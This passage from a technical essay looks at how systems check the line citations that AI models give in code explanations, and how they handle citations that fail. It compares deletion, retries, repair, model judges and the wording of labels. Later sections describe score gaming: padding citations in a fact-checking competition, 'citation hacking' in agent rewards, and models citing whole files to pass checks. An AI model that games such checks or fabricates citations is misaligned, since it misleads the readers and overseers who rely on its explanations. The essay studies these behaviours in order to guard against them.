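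A similar test of `is_valid` would need more than one change. Suppose an experimenter adds `return False` after the warning, so that expired tokens are rejected, and the model makes the same claim as before. The model may have relied on the function's name both times, or it may have read the lines both times and mistaken the warning for a rejection. The experimenter could then replace lines 16–17 with code unrelated to expiry, such as `record.last_used = now()`. A model that had misread the warning should now drop the claim, while one that relied on the name might repeat it and cite another line.

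Each version requires a new run of the model, plus several runs on the unchanged file to measure how much the answers vary by chance. A program that has only the finished answer and the snapshot can't perform this test.

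## What should happen when a citation fails?

The system should at least tell the reader, withdraw the claim or find better evidence. The worst response is to delete the citation and leave the claim standing. Suppose a model writes that expired tokens are rejected and cites `auth/validator.py:16-17`, a file that doesn't exist. A system can respond in six ways:

| Response | What the reader sees | Main risk |
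|---|---|---|
| Delete the citation | the bare claim | The claim looks as sound as before |
| Delete the claim too | nothing about expired tokens | A false alarm removes a true claim |
| Ask the model again | a new answer, perhaps with a new citation | The model finds a real line that doesn't support the claim |
| Repair the citation | the claim with a real line | The line was chosen to fit the claim |
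| Abstain | no answer | The reader loses the sound parts too |
| Show the failure | the claim, marked "cited file does not exist" | The reader has to investigate |

### Deleting the citation or the claim

When a program removes a failed citation but leaves the claim, the reader loses the one sign that the model may have made something up. If the sentences around the claim still have working citations, the reader may assume that those citations cover it too.

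Deleting a reference does less harm when the reference is the output. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, each with a list of the laws and rulings the judge relied on. A program removes any reference it can't find in the judgment, which mostly just shortens the list.

Vaquill withdraws the claim as well. Its program drops every citation whose quotation isn't in the source, and if no citations remain, it changes the answer to "not found". It does the same if the answer still contains the words of a failed quotation, because the reader would see those invented words.

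The company first tried a stricter rule, which rejected an answer if any quotation failed. By its own account, this wrongly discarded roughly 10 to 12% of answers in production, often over a spare quotation that the reader would never have seen. This is a practitioner's report without a sample size or method, but the figure is plausible. If a check wrongly rejects a share $f$ of sound citations, independently of each other, the strict rule discards

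$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

of the sound answers with $n$ citations. With $f = 2\%$ and five citations, that is already 9.6%.

Vaquill now requires only one citation per answer to pass the check. That makes sense for a short answer to a single question. But in an explanation of code with ten claims, one passing citation would let nine unsupported claims through, so a checker for explanations should require at least one passing citation for each claim.

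Deleting a claim can also hide important information. If a model correctly warns that `is_valid` accepts expired tokens but misspells the file path, deleting the claim hides a security flaw from the reader. It is unclear how much deletion helps. The search tool in *Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories* (2026) removes statements it classifies as unsupported, but the evaluation didn't measure whether the final answers were faithful to the code.

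### Asking the model again

Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, combine a closed list of sources with a limit on retries. Their assistant answers questions about photonics, the technology of light, and may cite only passages that it retrieved during the session. After the model has written a draft, the system

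1. gives every source a fixed identifier
2. matches the citations in the draft to these identifiers
3. rejects any citation that isn't on the list of retrieved evidence
4. produces a table linking each claim to a passage
5. releases the answer if all checks pass.

If a check fails, the system either goes back to an earlier step once or abstains. Experts preferred its answers to those of two simpler systems in blind comparisons, but these comparisons didn't test the citation policy separately from the rest of the assistant. For code, the closed list would contain the line ranges that the model had opened, so the policy would be a context check with a rule for handling failures.

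The limit on retries matters because each retry gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. If the model picks a real line with probability $p$ each time, the claim passes a location check within $k$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.6$, that is 60% after one attempt, 84% after two and 99% after five. Retrying until the check passes therefore replaces detectably faulty citations with faulty ones that a program can't recognise.

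The wording of the second request probably matters too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine, and the models had to cite from memory. Among the models that had been trained further after learning to predict text, asking for citations raised the estimated rate of fabrication from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%. A model that can read the code has less need to invent, but "give a valid citation" is still a poor instruction when no line supports the claim. The system should instead report why the citation failed and allow the model to withdraw the claim. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), however, permission to abstain made some models less likely to fabricate with confidence but didn't make their citations more correct.

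### Repairing the citation

If an edit has moved the cited lines without changing them, the program can safely update the line numbers. But other repairs involve choosing new evidence, as when WorldBench rebuilds quotations from line numbers or Arafat's system appends search results.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, test a replacement citation before accepting it. When a small model judges that a passage doesn't support a claim, their program ranks the other retrieved passages by the words they share with the claim and selects the best match. The model then judges whether that passage supports the claim. If it still finds no support, the system keeps the claim and flags it for the reader.

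The second judgement is essential because word matching can't tell whether a line supports a claim or contradicts it. For the claim "expired tokens are rejected", word matching would propose the log message in line 17 of `auth/session.py`. Even a good replacement isn't faithful, so the system should label the replacement as the system's own.

Withholding text does the least harm when the reader still has something useful. *Uncovering Code Insights* (Nevo, Raz and Yorav, 2025) describes a tool that adds the history and purpose of a piece of code to an ordinary explanation of what it does. A second model lists the claims in the addition and checks each one against the code and the project's discussions. If the addition fails this check, the tool shows only the ordinary explanation.

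For explanations of code, a reasonable policy is to correct the line numbers automatically when the cited lines have moved, ask the model once more when a file is missing or a line number is impossible, and then show any claim that still fails with the reason next to it. If an error in a claim could do serious damage, the system should withhold the claim until a person has checked it.

### What remains after the failures are gone

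Even the best response applies only to the citations that the check catches. Imagine 1,000 citations, of which 50 point to places that don't exist and 200 point to real lines that don't support their claims. The other 750 are sound. Before any check, the faulty share is

$$\frac{50 + 200}{1000} = 25\%.$$

A location check catches all 50 invented places. If the system removes them, the share becomes

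$$\frac{200}{950} \approx 21\%.$$

The check works perfectly here, but about one in five of the remaining citations is still faulty. Reducing that share further requires comparing the code with the claim, and the usual candidate for this is a model judge.

### Can models judge references?

The results for references to publications range from very poor to fairly good. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models check 100 entries, 50 of them invalid, from the reference lists of published papers. The models could search the internet, but their average accuracy was 38%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, scored 56%. It caught all 50 invalid entries but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. Because the average was worse than guessing, something about the entries or the prompt may have misled the models.

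Newer models did much better in a larger test. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on 1,119 entries without giving them access to databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty entries and rejected 16.1% of the valid ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many faulty entries but rejected 70.2% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 5.0% of the valid entries but missed more than half of the faulty ones.

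When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 2% of references are faulty, about nine in ten of Sonnet's flags would be wrong. GPT-5.1 rejected more valid entries with access to databases (47.8%) than without it (41.1%), because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it.

Kim and colleagues got the best results by running a rule-based program first and passing only uncertain entries to a model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method caught 99.0% of faulty entries and rejected 3.7% of valid ones. They treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

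We can infer little about code from these accuracy figures. Both tests check whether a publication exists with the stated details, which can be uncertain because no database lists every publication. A code snapshot lists every file, so a program can determine with certainty whether the cited file and lines exist. A code checker would use a model to judge whether the source supports the claim, and neither test measures that.

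The two-stage design also applies here, but it saves less work. A rule-based program can accept a reference once it has found the publication, but finding a cited line of code doesn't show that the line supports the claim. In the example, the judge would still have to read all 950 citations that passed the location check.

### Right document, wrong page

A test on American law comes closer to the problem of a real file cited with the wrong lines. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or just the page number. Fourteen model configurations judged each citation from the paragraph containing it and the text of the cited page. They caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They usually missed a wrong page because it was on the same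 topic. Some misses may not be errors, since lawyers agreed with the test's labels for only 84–88% of the examples they reviewed.

Applying two of these judges to the 1,000 citations shows the trade-off. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and rejected 4.1% of the sound citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% and rejected 13.1%. If the same rates held for code, the results would be:

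| Checks | Citations kept | Faulty citations kept | Sound citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 0 |
| Location check | 950 | 200 (21%) | 0 |
| Location check and Opus 4.6 | 846 | 127 (15%) | 31 |
| Location check and GPT-5.4 | 732 | 80 (11%) | 98 |

Deleting every citation GPT-5.4 rejects would roughly halve the share of faulty citations, but 98 of its 218 rejections would be false alarms. At that error rate, the system should flag rejected citations for the reader instead of deleting them. When Verma told the judges to check support on the cited page itself, they caught more citations to the wrong page but also rejected more sound ones.

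### Model judges on code

The tests on code are small or noisy. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 could tell if comments from an automatic code reviewer were grounded in the change under review. One ungrounded comment warned of a database attack, although the change didn't touch any database queries. People had marked 32 of the 143 comments as ungrounded. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of ungrounded comments caught, ranged from 0.67 to 0.85.

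Those scores may overstate how well the judges perform. The precision and recall reported beside the lowest F1 would give an F1 of 0.69, which doesn't match the reported value, so the figures may be averages over grounded and ungrounded comments. If the averages are weighted by the number of comments, a judge that accepted every comment would score about 0.68. Cost isn't much of an obstacle. The simplest method with Gemini 3 cost $0.009 per comment, so judging 950 citations at that price would cost less than $9.

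In *Delulu* (2026), model judges had to accept a correct piece of code and reject a faulty alternative. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, did both in 56–90% of cases, though some of the labels were wrong. Judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models reject more correct code.

*ProofPatch* (2026) looks for mathematical statements whose meaning changes when they are translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It compares strict evidence from the proof checker with the verdicts of a model judge. Flags based on the checker's evidence were usually right, but even a broader version of that evidence caught only 8.1% of the unfaithful translations, while the judge caught 87.2%. Letting the strict evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. On graduate-level mathematics,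 however, only 40 of the judge's 78 flags were right, compared with seven of the eight based on the broader evidence.

### Which judge, and how strict?

The measured share of unsupported citations depends heavily on the judge. Goo and colleagues found that it ranged from about 3% to about 18% when five judges checked the same set of answers. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of citations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%. The judges that had labelled the data agreed with a person about factual support in only 43–67% of 378 disputed cases.

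A judge can also change without notice. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of valid entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. A location check on a fixed snapshot doesn't have this problem.

Goo and colleagues set the judge's strictness using examples that people have labelled. They take $n$ unsupported citations, sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the one in position

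$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 90. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so the rule flags it with a probability of at least 90%. This says nothing about false alarms, and the probability no longer holds if the new errors are harder to spot than the examples. A code checker would therefore need its own labelled citations.

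### Raising the score without adding support

Post-processing can improve a citation score without making the text better supported. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to write fact-checking articles from supplied sources. The score was the average of four measures: agreement with a professional's article (*entailment*), citation precision, citation recall, and the share of the supplied evidence that the submitted article covered.

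Their program first set aside documents that were nearly empty or seemed unrelated to the claim. After a model wrote the article, the program added a sentence listing these documents as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". It also appended a citation for any source that the article named but didn't cite. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these steps are meant to improve the automatic score and don't verify that a source supports anything.

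| Measure | Competition's baseline | Truong and Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 |

The system came third out of nine. With the baseline's coverage, its average would have been 0.285, so coverage accounts for over 90% of its lead over the baseline. Not all of that gain comes from the appended names, because the program also gave the model at least one sentence from every source it classified as relevant. Truong and Tian didn't test the system without the appended names, so the names' share of the gain is unknown.

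A tool that explains code could list every retrieved file at the end. This would raise a score that counts cited files without adding evidence for any claim. Scoring each claim with its own citations prevents this.

### Training a model to pass the check

A model trained on such a score could learn similar tricks. Some agents are already trained on citation scores. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), citation quality makes up 20% of a research agent's reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards an agent when its cited documents contain everything needed for the answer. The agent can most easily earn that reward by citing every document it retrieves, which the paper calls "citation hacking", so the paper adds a penalty for irrelevant citations.

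Naboulsi looked for signs that ordinary training already rewards fake citations. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% after further training. A simple judge that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, preferred the further-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, and still did in 79% of pairs where the two answers differed by at most one citation.

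But most of the rise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions whose sources exist but are obscure, and it didn't. The models may simply have been following instructions to cite something. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the reward could settle the question.

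Citation rewards can also help. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is right, and reports that this discouraged shortcuts. The reward depends on a model judge and a known answer, which makes it harder to earn by citing an irrelevant source.

Nobody seems to have trained a model to pass a check of file and line citations. If someone did, the model could cite a whole file, such as `auth/session.py:1-40`, for every claim, because those lines always exist. If the reward were the share of citations that pass, the model could earn the full reward with one safe citation and leave its other claims uncited. Developers who choose between prompts or models by pass rate favor the same behavior, though less strongly. They should also track the number of citations per claim and the length of the cited ranges, and have people judge a separate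 sample of claims that isn't used to make the choice.

### What a "verified" label may say

A label should state which test the citation passed. In the example, 950 citations pass the location check. The label "location found" would be true for all of them, but "verified" suggests that the lines support the claim, which would be wrong for 200 of them.

Vaquill keeps an answer if at least one of its citations survives the checks, so the answer could still include a claim that lost its only citation. The company therefore promises too much when it says its checks guarantee that no claim appears after losing its support.

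More accurate labels would look like this:

| What the system did | What the label can say |
|---|---|
| Location check | "These lines exist at commit 4f2a91c" |
| Context check | "The model received these lines" |
| Text check | "The quoted words are on these lines" |
| Model judge | "GPT-5.4 judged on 5 December 2026 that these lines support the claim" |
| Test of the code | "`is_valid` returned True for one expired token" |
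| Failed location check | "No such file at commit 4f2a91c" |
| No check | "Not checked" |

The label on a judge model's verdict should include the model's name and the date, because verdicts differ between models and change over time. It should include an error rate only if someone has measured that rate on similar citations.

When a person has examined the evidence, the label can be more specific. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin used five verdicts to check their descriptions of research software: demonstrated, demonstrated in a weaker form, contradicted, not demonstrated, and undecidable from the source. Most code references in their survey led to a real line, but in a separate check of whether projects followed the design patterns attributed to them, the source contradicted 10 of 64 descriptions. The claim "expired tokens are rejected" would be labeled "contradicted" if it cited lines 16–18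 of `auth/session.py`, and "not demonstrated" if it cited only line 13.
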